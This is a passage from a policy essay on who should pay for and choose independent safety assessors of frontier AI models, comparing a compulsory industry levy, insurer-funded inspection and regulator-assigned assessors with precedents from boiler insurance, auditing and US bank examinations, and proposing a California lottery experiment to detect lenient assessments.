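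The levy has to be compulsory for this to work. The Federation's version is opt-in, so the largest developers, which would pay the most, could threaten to withdraw if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would stop any single developer from withholding its money, but the industry could still lobby the legislature to reduce the rate. As in Gujarat, someone other than the assessed firm would also have to choose the assessor.

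#### Payment by insurers

An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an honest assessment of how likely they are. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, an American firm founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured for this reason. After Enron, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen similarly suggested that companies insure their investors against false financial statements and that the insurer hire the auditor. Few if any companies took up the idea, so there is no evidence of how auditors hired this way would behave.

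Insurance also covers only part of a catastrophe. If Larkfield's policy paid out at most $1 billion and its model caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. The insurer might accept a test that caught common, moderate accidents but missed rare, enormous ones. Payment by insurers is therefore more promising for the ordinary harms that Fathom would leave to voluntary verification.

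#### Payment by regulators

A regulator that hires outside assessors or employs its own does not have to please the developer to stay in business. Regulators still vary in how strict they are. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how they rated the same banks, and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did.

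The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and in some cases had fewer resources. California's officials might also give weight to the local economy, since many of the largest AI companies are based in the state and pay taxes there. Having state and federal assessors take turns examining the same developer would help to expose leniency, as it did in banking.

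Before relying on state-assigned assessors, California could test whether they report problems more fully than assessors chosen by developers. The state could assign assessors to some evaluations by lottery, let developers choose them for the rest, and have a separate team repeat a sample of both. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment as large as Gujarat's, but each releases several models a year, and each release involves many tests. If the assessors chosen by developers reported fewer problems than the repeat tests found, and the assigned assessors did not, the state would have direct evidence from AI evaluations and would not have to extrapolate from factories.
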